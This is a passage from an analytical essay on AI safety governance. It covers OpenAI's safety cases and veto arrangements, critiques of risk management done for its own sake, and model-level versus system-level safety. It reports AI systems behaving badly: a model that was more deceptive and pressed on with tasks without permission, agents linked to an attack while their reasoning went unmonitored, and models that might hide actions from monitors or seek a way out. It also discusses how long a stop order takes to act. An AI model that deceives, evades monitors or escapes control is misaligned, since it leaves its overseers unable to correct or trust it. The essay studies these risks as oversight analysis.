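OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but the September guidelines would give safety staff more power over training. A colleague would write a dissenting report on each safety case, and the people in charge of the run would have to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then each have a veto. This would make the head of safety a controller of training runs whom a majority of colleagues could not override. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. An analyst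 would want to know what happened to the last person who used a veto, and whether the chief executive could reverse one.

### Analyses that change no decision

Kroll and colleagues warn that people can end up doing risk management for its own sake, without reducing any risk. Companies have an incentive to let this happen, because safety work seems to add cost and delay. The resulting analysis may still be accurate, so a reader has to look at how the company used it. One sign of the problem is that staff finished the analysis after the decision it was meant to inform. Another is that they submit almost the same list of hazards for every model.

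Staff can also test a system carefully against the wrong goal. Kroll and colleagues describe software that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers were concerned about bias, but they used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that they built the system correctly, from validation, which is checking that they built the right system. The software could have passed verification by predicting costs perfectly, even though cost was a poor measure of illness.

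Safety cases are open to the same misuse. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see significant limits in the safety cases that alignment researchers have developed. In its September text, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

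Someone writing a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, and may address only the dangers that are easy to answer. STPA can help because analysts list the ways control could fail before anyone argues that it won't, and the writer then has to respond to the whole list. OpenAI's dissenting report serves a similar purpose. OpenAI would also make senior leaders directly responsible for the safety case and include safety in their performance reviews. These are sensible measures, but a dissenting report can become routine too. The company could publish how many of these reports have led it to change or stop a run.

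OpenAI said in November that safety cases slow its releases. This suggests that safety cases have some effect, although useless paperwork would also cause delay. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that emerging standards, including ISO 42001, inform the company's approach to risk. ISO 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI, but a company could have all the procedures it calls for and still fail to find an important hazard.

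### Whether safety depends on the model or the system

These obstacles matter less to people who think the main danger lies in the model and the main task is therefore to test and improve it. Dobbe (2025) objects to this view in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, arguing that people can design safety into a whole system but never into a model alone. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He was responding to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI and concentrated on technical ways to reduce them. The report partly supports him, since it accepts that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

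Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They think these questions distract from how people, organisations and machines interact in existing systems.

Researchers who worry about misaligned models, which act against their makers' intentions, object with good reason that an organisational analysis can show who has the power to stop a model, but not what the model will do. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more deceptive than its predecessor and would press on with a task without asking permission. OpenAI built both models within a short time, so studying its organisation would probably have revealed little about this difference. Staff found it by testing the model, and OpenAI cancelled the release.

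The events of July 2026 support both sides. OpenAI published its account of the persistent model on 20 July, the same day its staff linked the company's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. By then it had built a monitor for that model's sessions in internal use, but no AI monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in the tests that led to the attack. An analyst might have needed to study the organisation to find this gap in coverage, but studying the models as well would have given them more reason to expect agents to look for a way out.

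Kroll and colleagues, like Dobbe, are right that a good model does not make a system safe. Even a perfectly aligned agent could receive an impossible task or work from a policy that harms people outside the company. But Kroll and colleagues go too far in rejecting the idea of danger from AI itself. If a model can hide its actions from a monitor, the people in charge may never receive an alert, however clear their roles are. The model's tendencies therefore partly determine which controls will work.

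Carlucci and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary, and an analyst needs both to judge whether a company can stop a model in time. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. At the 12 actions a minute assumed in the earlier example, an agent would complete 7 more actions in that time. Studying the organisation can show how long someone takes to give the order, while testing the model can show whether 7 actions are enough to do serious harm and whether a monitor would notice the danger beforehand.

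OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. This property of the model determines whether the organisation's feedback works. Anews reports that OpenAI's November proposal for common limits would make the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

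### A test for a company's analysis

A reader can judge a company's hazard analysis by asking which decisions changed because of it, and who checked it.

A company answers the question about decisions well if it names one, gives its date, and explains what it would otherwise have done and which scenario changed its mind. Google's analysis of its road-closure program meets this standard fairly well, because the engineers found a specific flaw before anyone had built the program. OpenAI also changed course when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but according to the published reasons, it did so because of tests of the model, not an analysis of the company. The reader should also ask for an important finding that the company decided not to act on, and the reason. If the company can't name one, the analysts may have avoided findings that would be expensive to act on.

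The person who checked the analysis should not depend on the release for pay or promotion, and should have seen the evidence as well as the conclusions. They should also have run some tests themselves, such as timing a practice stop at night or asking staff to demonstrate the remedies for ten randomly chosen scenarios. Without an independent check, the reader has only the company's word that the remedies work. If someone has checked but no decision has changed, the reader should ask whether the analysis came too late or managers ignored it.
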